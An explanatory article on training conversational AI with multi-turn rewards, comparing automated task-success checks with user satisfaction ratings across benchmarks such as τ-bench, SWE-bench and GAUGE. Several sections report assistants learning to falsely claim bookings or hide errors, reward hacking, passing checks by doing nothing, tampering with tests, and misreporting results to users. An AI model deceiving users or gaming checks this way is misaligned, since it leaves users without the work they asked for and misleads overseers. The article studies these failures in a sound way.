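# Task success and user satisfaction as rewards for training conversational AI

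## Two ways to score a conversation

Conversational AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large language models, which are programs that have learned from a vast amount of text to produce text one word or part of a word at a time. After this first stage of training, a model can continue a text but answers questions poorly. Developers therefore train it further, and one of their main methods is reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, the output gets a score, called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

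For years developers mostly scored single replies. In the standard method, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), people compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the assistant to write replies that the second model rates highly. But people use assistants in conversations of many messages, and increasingly to complete tasks. Training for that calls for a multi-turn reward, which scores the whole conversation or a message's effect on the rest of it.

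Such a score can come from checking what happened or from asking the user how it went. For example, a user might ask an assistant to book a flight to New York on Friday. The assistant can search for flights and make reservations through software tools, and the user sees its messages but not the tools' output. Afterwards, a program could check the airline's database for the reservation, or the user could press thumbs up or thumbs down. The two will usually agree, but an assistant in training goes through a great many conversations and will also learn from the ones where they disagree.

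### How a score changes behaviour

Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Iterative Policy Optimization*. Before each assistant message, the state is the conversation so far. The assistant's policy, its learned way of choosing what to do next, gives a probability to every possible next message. Each assistant message and user reply are added to the state until the episode ends, because the user leaves or the matter is settled. In the simplest case, the reward is zero until there is an outcome, such as a completed task, a resolved complaint or a purchase.

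What happens to the score next is easiest to see in numbers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, trained an assistant on airline and retail tasks by running each task eight times and giving a conversation 1 if it completed the task and 0 if it did not. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares each conversation with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

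Suppose two of the eight conversations end with the right flight booked. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the messages and tool calls in the two successful conversations more likely and those in the other six less likely.

This procedure doesn't identify which message made the difference. *EPO* (2025) points out that every turn shares the final reward, so a pointless remark in a successful conversation gets the same credit as the question that made it succeed. Over enough conversations, the credit for pointless remarks should average out, since they appear in failures too. Training favors whatever tends to precede a high score, including things the designers never had in mind. Some researchers add finer signals to speed this up. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026),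 which trains assistants to draw out what a user needs, adds to the final score a reward for the information each question obtains and an estimate of where the question leads.

All of this takes many conversations, and real users will not sit through thousands of clumsy ones, so developers often substitute a user simulator, a language model that plays the user, usually with a written goal that the assistant cannot see. The quality of the trained assistant depends on how lifelike the simulator is. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical assistants against different simulators, and 283 people compared the results. The assistant trained with a model merely told to act as a user won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance, while the one trained with a simulator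 fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58%. Jiang and colleagues propose a method that needs no simulator, in which developers deploy the assistant, log a batch of real conversations with their outcomes, retrain on the batch and deploy again, although they tested it on simulated negotiations.

### Why the whole conversation

Scoring one reply at a time is simpler, and much of the field has done it. A statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that many methods treat each prompt as an independent problem and ignore how the reply affects the rest of the conversation. This works badly for clarifying questions, because their value lies in the answer they make possible two messages later.

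Suppose half of the people who ask for a "Friday" flight want the morning and half the evening, and the request doesn't reveal which. An assistant that guesses books the right flight half the time, while one that asks first gets it right every time but sends one more message. If a correct booking scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each of the assistant's messages subtracts a small amount c, guessing scores 0.5 − c on average and asking scores 1 − 2c, so asking scores higher whenever c is below 0.5. A rater who sees only the assistant's next message compares a finished booking with a question that hasn't achieved anything yet. The whole-conversation score also discourages needless questions. If the user wrote "Friday morning", asking about the time would only lower the score by c.

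Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that ordinary preference labels had this flaw, because annotators who judge only the next message may favour a complete answer that presumes too much. They tested labels based on the later outcome, using factual questions with several defensible readings. A simulated user answered the model's clarifying question, the model gave its final answer, and the clarifying question was labelled by whether that answer was the one the user wanted. With Llama 2 as the base model, training on these labels scored 32.8 for matching users' intended answers (F1, out of 100), against 28.3 for training with a conventional reward model that scored the question alone. With Llama 3, the conventional reward model made the questions slightly worse than before that training, while labels from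 the later outcome improved them. The models were small and the exchanges short, but the comparison isolates the effect of timing well because the same candidate questions were judged at different moments.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, turned the idea into a general formula. The value of a message m is

average of R(conversation so far + m + the rest, given the user's goal)

where R scores a finished conversation and the average runs over the ways the conversation might continue after m. They estimate it by letting a user simulator play out several continuations for a few turns. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant's help, the resulting model raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. Their R combines a task score, a penalty for length and another model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, so the study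 cannot tell which of these did the work.

Scoring a whole conversation can give credit for a good question, but only if the score measures something worth having. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports an experiment in which the reward for a conversation was the average of a reward model's scores for each reply. The policy learned to exploit that reward model with several of the same tricks it had found in single-reply training, including stacking several questions into one message.

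### The two rewards

Let w be the state of the world when the conversation ends, and g a goal. Then

task success = S(w, g)

where S is the outcome check, the procedure that decides whether w meets g. For the flight, w is the airline's database and S gives 1 if the database holds the reservation that g describes. In Wu and colleagues' experiments the check takes the final answer or document from the conversation and compares it with a reference solution, or runs the finished code against tests. S need not be all or nothing. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, a test of assistants that operate a web browser, use the share of a task's requirements that the assistant met.

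The other reward depends on the user's mind. Let b be what the user believes has happened by the end, and e how the user feels about it and about the conversation:

satisfaction = f(b, e)

This formula has no w, so the world affects the rating only through what the user believes and feels. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the role of belief. In its model, a person sees only some of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and scores the value they would expect if that belief were right. In one example, an assistant installs software and hides the error message when the installation fails. A person who takes the absence of an error message as a good sign scores the hidden failure above a visible one, so the assistant learns to hide errors.

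Users notice a lot, so their ratings still carry a good deal of information about the world. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) built user simulators that rate each reply from 1 to 5, reasoning only from what a user could observe. They then trained a small assistant to maximise its average rating. The share of specific requirements its answers met rose from 28.8% to 41.4%, as scored by a separate judge with a checklist.

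S takes a goal as an input, so somebody has to write the goal down before success can be checked. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of customer-service assistants that also supplied Zhao and colleagues' training tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues wrote each simulated user's instructions so that only one final state of the database would be correct. They ran every retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguities, and ended with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A rating doesn't require anyone to state the user's goal, so a thumbs up works as well for a poem or advice about a quarrel as for a reservation. Ratings also cost the provider nothing to collect.

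When no program can check the result and no user is available to rate it, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that reads a conversation or a result and scores it. A judge can score task success by comparing the result with a goal, or user satisfaction by estimating how pleased the user would be. Suh and colleagues' training reward was the average of two judges' scores from 0 to 10, and the judges could read the user's intent, which was hidden from the assistant. They used three different judges for the final evaluation because an assistant can learn the quirks of the judges used in its training.

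### Four endings

The user has asked for a flight to New York on Friday morning. This is the initial goal, and the final goal is whatever the user wants or accepts by the end of the conversation. The table shows both rewards for four possible endings. The user gives the rating right after the conversation, before the trip.

| Ending | Task success, checked against the initial goal | Task success, checked against the final goal | Satisfaction |
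|---|---|---|---|
| Booked as asked | 1 | 1 | High |
| Not booked, and the assistant reports this honestly | 0 | 0 | Low |
| Not booked, but the assistant reports a booking | 0 | 0 | High |
| A different flight booked, after the assistant talked the user into it | 0 | 1 | Probably high |

The first two rows are mostly straightforward, though a correct booking usually, but not always, gets a "high" rating. Li and colleagues tested nine models on the same 74 tasks. Simulated users of different ages and backgrounds made the requests in their own words and rated the results. When the assistant completed the whole task, it got the top rating 62.7% of the time and a 3 or lower 25.9% of the time. In one run, the assistant failed the task because it stopped before sending a job offer, but the simulated user still gave it 5 out of 5. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) includes a travel case in which an assistant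 earned full credit for the task but none for helping in the way the user had asked. Another assistant, which asked for confirmation before acting, got full marks on both.

Those gaps arise because users care about more than the written task. The false report differs because the user wants exactly what the check looks for but wrongly believes they got it. Task success is 0 because the database has no reservation, but satisfaction is high, and equals that for a real booking if the lie is convincing enough. The scenario comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024), in which a model trained on simulated users' feedback learned to report bookings that didn't exist.

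When an assistant fails to make a booking, task success gives it a score of 0 whether it admits the failure or falsely reports success, while user satisfaction gives the false report a higher score. τ-bench's original reward also checked whether the assistant had told the user certain required facts, but Zhao and colleagues removed this check from their training because it interfered with learning to use the tools. Without it, what the assistant tells the user about the result has no direct effect on its task success score.

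If the assistant persuaded a user who had asked for a Friday flight to fly on Saturday, S depends on which goal the reservation is checked against. The Saturday reservation is a failure under the original request but a complete success under what the user had agreed to by the end. Friday may have been sold out and Saturday the best remaining option, or Saturday may just have been easier to book. The database would hold the same reservation in either case, so a reward that accepts the final goal would give both the same score.

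## How outcomes are checked, and where the checks err

An outcome check compares the assistant's result with something people prepared in advance: tests for a program, a reference answer for a factual question, or the database records that a correct booking would produce. Each check can pass bad work or fail good work. On a benchmark, these errors only make the score misleading, but in training, the assistant also learns from them.

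### Running tests on code

SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding assistants, consists of bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The assistant gets a report and the project's code as it stood before a human developer resolved it, and has to write a change to the code, called a patch. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that software engineers had vetted. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that a program runs two groups of tests on each patch. The first group fails on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the problem. The second group already passed on the old code and should still pass, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both groups, and the assistant never sees the tests.

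Running tests on a patch can in principle accept any patch that behaves correctly, however the assistant wrote it. But the tests come from the human developer's own change, and people write such tests to check one particular solution. They can therefore reject a correct patch that solves the problem differently, or miss mistakes they weren't written to catch.

### Matching an answer to a reference

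When a task ends in an answer, the simplest check is whether it matches the reference answer character for character. This check rejects "forty-two" when the reference is "42". Some benchmarks only check whether the reference appears somewhere in the reply, which accepts "it is not 42" and a reply that lists every number from 1 to 100.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten popular benchmarks for AI agents and found flaws in how seven of them judged outcomes. WebArena, which tests assistants that use websites, did not penalize irrelevant material around a correct answer, and its LLM judge accepted empty replies on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A". These flaws overstated performance by up to 5.2%. Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which checks understated performance by 5.3% because they relied on unstated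 assumptions about how a model would format its answer.

### Comparing a database with its expected state

A booking or a return leaves a record, so a program can compare the records at the end of the conversation with the expected ones. τ-bench, the customer-service test that supplied MUA-RL's training tasks, checks outcomes this way.

The simulated customer, Mei Davis, has hidden instructions to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief. The assistant sees only what she writes. It has tools for looking up orders and products and changing them, and a document of company rules, which the benchmark calls a policy (unrelated to the assistant's learned policy). Under the rules, a customer can return or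 exchange items from a delivered order only once. The assistant therefore has to work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her both amounts, and return the bottle.

Yao and colleagues score the conversation with

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that this single return would produce, and r_output is 1 if the assistant's messages contain both "54.04" and "41.64". Since the two are multiplied, missing either one gives 0. The assistant can look things up in any order and phrase its messages as it likes. But Yao and colleagues concede that r = 1 doesn't guarantee success. An assistant that returned the bottle without asking Davis to confirm would break the company rules and still leave exactly the right database.

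The successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), covers cases where the user has to act as well as the assistant. It adds a telecom domain in which the simulated user holds a simulated phone. If mobile data fails because the phone is in airplane mode, the assistant can't switch that off and has to talk the user through it. The tasks combine small faults of this kind. For each fault, the designers wrote a function that creates it, the steps that repair it and an assertion that must hold afterwards, such as "the phone has service".

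A task in τ²-bench can use up to five kinds of check: the database comparison, facts the assistant must mention, assertions about the final state, statements about the conversation (such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue"), and a list of actions that must have occurred. The telecom tasks use only assertions. For airline and retail, *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) counts a task as complete only if both the database and the required facts are right. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), which compares these results with satisfaction ratings, notes that some retail scoring also depends on a language model that judges a statement about the conversation.

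An assertion that the phone has service checks nothing else, so it would also pass an assistant that had needlessly changed the customer's plan. An exact comparison catches every stray change, but it fails any good outcome that the designers didn't foresee, which is why Yao and colleagues worked so hard to ensure that each task had only one. New benchmarks still use exact comparison, including *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), which applies it to 1,000 tasks in ten domains.

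### From a check to a reward

Zhao and colleagues took the strictest approach in MUA-RL. A conversation gets 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Earlier training methods had often also rewarded well-formed tool calls and choosing the right tool. MUA-RL does not, because Zhao and colleagues argue that these extra rewards discourage exploration and give the assistant something to exploit. They also dropped the check for required facts, so in the Davis task an assistant that returned the bottle without mentioning either amount would have received full reward.

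Their largest model's completion rate rose from 47.6% to 72.6% on the retail tasks and from 18.5% to 46.5% on the airline tasks. Part of the gain came from an earlier stage in which the model imitated about 2,000 example conversations, which brought it to 58.9% on retail and 36.0% on airline. The model had also trained on these same tasks. On τ²-bench's telecom problems, which it hadn't seen, its completion rate rose only from 24.8% to 28.3%.

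With an all-or-nothing reward, the assistant learns nothing from a group when all eight conversations fail, because every advantage is zero. If the assistant solves a hard problem once in 25 attempts, all eight will fail in about 72% of groups (0.96^8).

Partial credit gets around this. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on 90 coding problems. With a reward only for passing the whole test suite, its score on 25 other problems rose only from 4% to 4.2%. With a reward equal to the share of tests passed, it reached 22%. They describe the score as the share of tests passed too, so the comparison favours the second reward, but the gap is large. When the tests came from two other language models instead of the project, the score reached 7.2% and 9.3%. Results in a text adventure game were mixed. Frequent intermediate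 rewards raised one algorithm's success rate from 41% to 58%, while a moderate number of them lowered it to 29%.

Partial credit also makes sense only if half a task is worth something. Suppose a user wants a different flight, and the airline's rules require the assistant to cancel the old ticket and book a new one. If each step earns half a point, an assistant that cancels the old ticket and then fails to book a new one earns 0.5. An assistant that leaves the ticket alone and explains the problem earns 0, although its user still has a flight.

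### Bad work that passes

τ-bench includes requests that the assistant should refuse, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change. The correct final database is then the original one. Zhu and colleagues noticed that an agent that returns empty replies and never touches a tool leaves the database in this state too. It passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, and on the airline tasks it beat an agent that used GPT-4o.

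Some later models also scored below 38%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results on the same 50 airline tasks, with 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 30% for GPT-5 and 10% for DeepSeek R1. An assistant that does nothing passes 19 of the 50. GPT-5 passed 15, so it must have failed at least four tasks that doing nothing would have passed, and DeepSeek R1 must have failed at least 14. Declining an improper request evidently takes some skill, so it makes sense to test it. But the check gives the same credit to an assistant that read the rules and refused as to one that never replied.

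In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, an agent can also pass the check for required facts by copying the entire database into its reply, because the expected text appears there word for word. The telecom tasks of τ²-bench don't have the first problem, because Barres and colleagues used a program to confirm that each task stays unsolved until someone has carried out every repair step.

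Tests that cover too few cases cause the same kind of error in code. KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics chips, ran each program on random numbers but always in arrays of the same shape. Programs that would have failed on other shapes passed, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the rate of correct programs by 31 percentage points. In some benchmarks, an agent could also tamper with the tests and get full marks without doing the task.

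Even sound tests set a lower standard than real projects do. The best evidence is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified problems, and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. Most of the model patches had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so these decisions depend a lot on chance and taste. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% approval scores 50%. After this adjustment, approval was still about 24 percentage points below the test score, and METR concludes that maintainers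 would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

Some of the patches were rejected over style or project conventions, and others because they didn't solve the problem or broke something elsewhere. METR cautions that the models had only one attempt and no feedback, unlike a human developer, so the study doesn't show that they can't write acceptable code. That caveat matters less for training, where the reward goes to the patch as submitted. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better.

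Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, built the FrontierCode benchmark to test whether code meets maintainers' standards. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* reports that grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's checklist, which covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, tidiness and the project's conventions. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. This kind of check is much closer to what a project needs, but training can use up thousands of tasks, and writing that many at 40 hours each would be expensive.

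### Good work that fails

Checks also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task didn't call for. For example, one set of tests imported a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct patch failed if its author had picked another name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One of these problems came from a human change that fixed three bugs, but the description mentioned only one.

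OpenAI chose problems that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but it still amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. METR found fewer errors when it showed maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one problem. That is a small sample, and the two results measure different things, because a test that would reject some correct patches can still be right to reject a particular patch.

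OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation because an OpenAI audit found that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so thin that incomplete work passes. The best models had reached 80.3% by then, and if 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

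In customer-service tasks, the simulated user can also cause errors by giving wrong information that leads the assistant to leave the database in the wrong state. Barres and colleagues put the simulator's error rate in τ-bench's retail tasks at 40%, and its critical error rate at 12%. In the telecom domain, where the simulated phone constrains what the user can do, the rates were 16% and 6%.

All of these errors come from faulty tests or simulators, but a check can also work as designed and still fail an assistant for doing what the user asked. PersonaCUABench, from October 2026, measures how often this happens. Li and colleagues tested nine models on 74 tasks, each requested in five ways: once in the original wording and once by each of four simulated people from a cast of 44. The simulated people knew the original task, but the assistant saw only the conversation. Li and colleagues checked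 all 3,330 runs against the original task, and average completion fell from 0.689 with the original wording to 0.441 with the simulated people.

Most of this drop reflects real failures. In 59.9% of the 1,230 cases where a model did worse than on the original wording, it attempted what the user asked for and got something wrong. In 17.1%, the only requirements it missed were ones the user had never mentioned. But in 11.2%, the user had asked the model to stop before the last step, for instance to show a draft before sending it, and the model did so. The check counted these cases as failures because the last step hadn't been done. They all came from tasks that required an action, such as sending an email or booking a stay, and made up 138 of the 343 cases (40%) where a model did worse on those tasks. Expert users asked for such stops most often.

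Asking questions could lower a model's score. When Li and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before acting, its completion of the action tasks in their original wording fell from 0.583 to 0.472, because the simulated users answered with conditions that weren't in the written task. The check therefore penalized good questions whenever the answer revealed a wish that nobody had written down, although scoring whole conversations was supposed to give credit for such questions.

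The simulated users' ratings also had errors. Average satisfaction fell from 4.04 out of 5 with the original wording to between 3.10 and 3.59 for the four groups of simulated people. Fully completed tasks got the top rating 84.1% of the time with the original wording and 62.7% of the time among the simulated people. But the users believed that 56% of 800 failed action runs were done, and still believed this of 27% after seeing what had changed on the website. This was partly because assistants misreported the result, in 26% of the losing action cases and 45% of the losing information cases. Excluding the requested stops, satisfaction averaged 3.47 in action cases with a misreport and 3.13 in those without. One model, GPT-5.6-terra, played all of these people, so the figures illustrate how checks and ratings can diverge but do not measure how real users behave.

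### Which errors training amplifies

Whether a check's errors harm training depends on whether the assistant's choices can affect them, so an error rate that is tolerable on a benchmark can be harmful in training, and vice versa.

Suppose a check passes a share α of bad outcomes and fails a share β of good ones, purely at random. An assistant that truly succeeds with probability p then has an average reward of

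α + (1 − α − β) × p

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, an assistant that succeeds 60% of the time has an average score of 0.52, and one that succeeds 40% of the time has an average score of 0.38. The errors shrink the gap from 0.20 to 0.14, which slows learning, but the better assistant still scores higher. Random errors don't change what the assistant should do to raise its score, as long as α and β add up to less than 1.

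A systematic error that lets an assistant get a false pass at will becomes more common with training, because each false pass makes the assistant more likely to repeat it. On the airline tasks, for example, Zhao and colleagues' largest model started at 18.5% and could have doubled its score by never doing anything. It reached 46.5% without learning to stay silent, probably because training only reinforces what an assistant tries, and a model that has just imitated thousands of helpful conversations rarely tries silence. Their smallest model ended at 29.5%, below what silence would have scored. An easy false pass is most dangerous when the real task is too hard, since it may then be the only attempt in the group that passes.

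Errors in checking do less damage when they affect all of the assistant's attempts equally. If a test requires a function name that nobody could guess, all eight attempts fail, and the only harm is wasted computing. But if one attempt happens to use the name, the formula from MUA-RL gives it an advantage of about +2.6 and the other seven about −0.4, although some of those may be just as good. Training then favours whatever produced the name, which could well be memory. OpenAI describes a problem whose tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's published release notes. A milder error is that tests don't distinguish tidy patches from untidy ones when both pass, so the assistant will write whichever kind it already tends to produce.

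False failures are most worrying when a worse action passes. Suppose a user asks to see an email before it is sent. In four of eight attempts, the assistant shows the draft and stops. In the other four, it sends the email anyway. A check for whether the email was sent scores the first four 0 and the others 1, giving them advantages of −1 and +1. Training on this check would teach the assistant to ignore the user's request, and it would learn this faster if the check detected sent emails more reliably.

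Developers can find many of the other errors before training by running the check on an agent that does nothing and on several solutions they know to be correct. Neither test would expose this error, because the check correctly scores the task as written, which differs from what this user wanted. In PersonaCUABench, the simulated users judged 62% of the stops they had asked for to be done, while the check marked all of them as failures.

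## What a satisfaction rating measures

A user's satisfaction rating is a single number that reflects whether the task seems done, how long it took, how the assistant spoke, and the user's mood before the conversation. What an assistant learns from the rating depends on how much each of these factors affects it.

### Success minus costs

Researchers tried to separate these ingredients long before large language models existed. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, wanted to compare spoken dialogue systems such as train timetable services. In their main example, agent A confirms each detail with a separate question and takes 23 utterances to find an evening train from Turin to Milan. Agent B slips its confirmations into the next question and takes 10, but it leaves more misunderstandings uncorrected. Which agent is better depends on how much callers mind a long call compared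 with a wrong answer. Walker and colleagues proposed to learn this from the callers' own ratings:

predicted satisfaction = α × N(κ) − (w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …)

Here κ measures task success, and each c is a cost, such as the number of utterances, the time taken or the number of repairs after a misunderstanding. N puts all the measures on a common scale. Users fill in a survey after each call, and a linear regression finds the weights α and w that best predict their answers.

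To compute κ, Walker and colleagues list the facts that the caller and the system have to exchange (two cities, a part of the day and a departure time) and compare the values each call arrived at with the correct ones:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of values that match, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. In invented results for 100 calls to each agent, 79.5% of A's values and 59% of B's match, and 7.9% would match by chance. κ is therefore 0.777 for A and 0.555 for B, so A has the higher overall score unless the regression gives length a large enough weight.

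The model became a standard baseline, and *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) describes it as still in wide use. But according to *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), a regression fitted to one system predicted ratings much better for one new system than for another, and it could not distinguish between different groups of users.

PARADISE also has no term for what the user believes, so it can't account for a caller who is content with a wrong departure time. Success and satisfaction tend to be weakly correlated in other software too. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) cites a meta-analysis of usability studies in which efficiency, effectiveness and satisfaction had an average correlation of about 0.2 with one another (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one).

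### Effort, tone and timing

Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, had 776 people each talk to one of seven voice assistants for up to ten minutes and rate it from 1 to 6. Among the 621 who voiced a complaint or suggested an improvement, 42.8% found the speech robotic, 23.7% said that the assistant had failed at a task, 23.0% found it slow and 17.2% found it long-winded. Failure seems to have mattered more to the rating than robotic speech did, though far fewer people mentioned it. Across single conversations, the overall rating correlated at 0.78 with how effective people thought the assistant had been, and at 0.63 with how natural they found it. The same person judged both effectiveness and overall quality, so the 0.78 correlation shows that people care about success as far as they can judge it.

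An assistant's tone can raise satisfaction ratings even when the judge ignores task success. For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) generated 9,000 hotel and restaurant conversations in which a simulated user had one of ten personality traits. Two LLM judges compared pairs of conversations and chose the assistant that the user would probably find more satisfying. They were told to disregard task success. An assistant told to adapt to the user's behaviour won 60% of comparisons against one without that instruction, and lost 35%. It made more claims that the search results didn't support, but it also met users' requirements better, so its improvement wasn't limited to tone. Telling the assistant the user's trait worked less well. With disagreeable users, two of the three models became hostile when told the trait, and lost 68% of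 comparisons to the version that wasn't told.

A satisfaction rating can only reflect what has happened by the time the user gives it. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, asks users for a rating of one to five stars whenever the agent stops work. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, chose this moment so that each rating would refer to a specific piece of work. But a user who answers straight away may not have run the code yet, and a bug that appears the next day can't affect the rating. A rating given in hindsight could reflect the bug, but it would arrive later, and more users would probably ignore the request.

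Most users ignore requests for a rating. Chen and colleagues collected more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users, and only about 5% of interactions received a rating. Users who gave ratings sent noticeably more messages than those who didn't, but the two groups differed little on the other 14 features compared, including signs of frustration and errors by the agent. That is fairly reassuring, although none of these features directly measures how users who gave no rating felt. Even a modest difference in response rates can distort the average. If pleased users rate 8% of their sessions and displeased users 4%, an assistant that pleases half its users will find that two-thirds of its ratings are positive. The average would also rise if the unhappiest users left before the question appeared.

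### Filling in the missing ratings

Because so few conversations have ratings, developers who want a satisfaction reward for every conversation have to estimate most of the rewards. They can use what the user does next, such as thanking the assistant, repeating the question or asking for a human. They can also train a model on the rated conversations or use an LLM judge.

Liang, Takanobu and colleagues (2021), in *Turn-Level User Satisfaction Estimation in E-commerce Customer Service*, wanted an estimate after every turn, so that a human could take over before the customer gave up. Asking customers at every turn would annoy them, so the training data had only one label per conversation: 840 satisfying and 454 dissatisfying. Their estimator keeps a running score:

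score after turn t = score after turn t − 1 + predicted change at turn t

During training, the estimator scores one satisfying and one dissatisfying conversation, and receives a reward of 1 if the satisfying one ends with the higher score and −1 if not. On new conversations, it scored a satisfying one above a dissatisfying one 85.9% of the time. This fell to 78.3% without the customer's intent as an input, and to 82.6% without the wording of the messages. Some of the estimator's accuracy therefore probably comes from the fact that certain kinds of request tend to end badly whatever the assistant does.

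Coding sessions are harder to judge. Chen and colleagues gave three LLM judges the full record of each session, and the judges' scores correlated at only 0.14 to 0.23 with the users' ratings. The judges were also harsher than the users. A simpler statistical model with 15 features did better, but its correlation was still only 0.29, which means it explained about 8% of the variation in ratings. The most informative features were the sentiment of the user's messages and whether the agent had pushed code, meaning uploaded it to the shared project.

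An estimate this weak can still help to compare two versions of an agent. For each version, Chen and colleagues calculate

average = average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

where λ is larger when the predictions are more reliable. The predictions correct for an unrepresentative draw of rated sessions, and the real ratings keep systematic errors in the predictions from biasing the result. This narrowed the margins of error by about 40%. It assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population, which is the very thing that selective answering puts in doubt. It also yields an average, whereas training needs a score for each conversation, and a correction to the average does nothing for the errors in those.

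LLM judges seem much better at estimating satisfaction when researchers compare their ratings with those of other observers. In GAUGE, two judges that saw only what a customer would see had correlations of 0.85 and 0.83 with a panel of human raters. But the panel and the judges read the same transcripts under similar instructions, so their agreement shows that they read a conversation alike, not that either would match the customer's own rating.

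### A panel that could not tell success from failure

GAUGE contains the most direct evidence on whether satisfying conversations are also successful. Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 configurations on the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench. They deliberately impaired four of the configurations and simulated customers who ranged from cooperative to rude. Three annotators who didn't know the outcomes then rated 150 transcripts from 1 to 7.

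The panel gave 40 of the 150 transcripts a rating of at least 5, which Bodhwani and colleagues count as satisfied. The assistant had failed the task in 23 of these (57.5%), nearly the same rate as in the full sample (86 of 150, or 57.3%), so a high rating did not indicate whether it had succeeded. Across all 150, the correlation between satisfaction and success was −0.147. Ratings of the assistant's respect, clarity and helpfulness, and of whether the rater would return, were no better indicators of success.

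With only 40 transcripts, the true failure rate among satisfying conversations could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 72%. The correlation uses all 150 transcripts and could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.01, so even a weak positive relationship is unlikely in a sample like this one.

In one of the failures, a customer wanted to change the T-shirts in all his pending orders to purple ones in a particular size and fabric. The assistant checked his identity, listed the options and said it had made both changes. The panel gave the conversation 5.5, but one pending order was unchanged, and nothing in the messages showed this.

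Three of the four crippled configurations had a severe limit on message length, which can cut a message off partway, and the panel gave them average ratings between 2.7 and 3.1. The fourth had a limit on the number of steps, so its messages were intact but the conversation stopped before the assistant could finish the task. It completed none of its tasks and still averaged 4.6, higher than seven of the eight working configurations. Each average comes from only about a dozen transcripts, but the pattern makes sense, since a rater who notices a cut-off sentence can still easily miss that a booking was never made.

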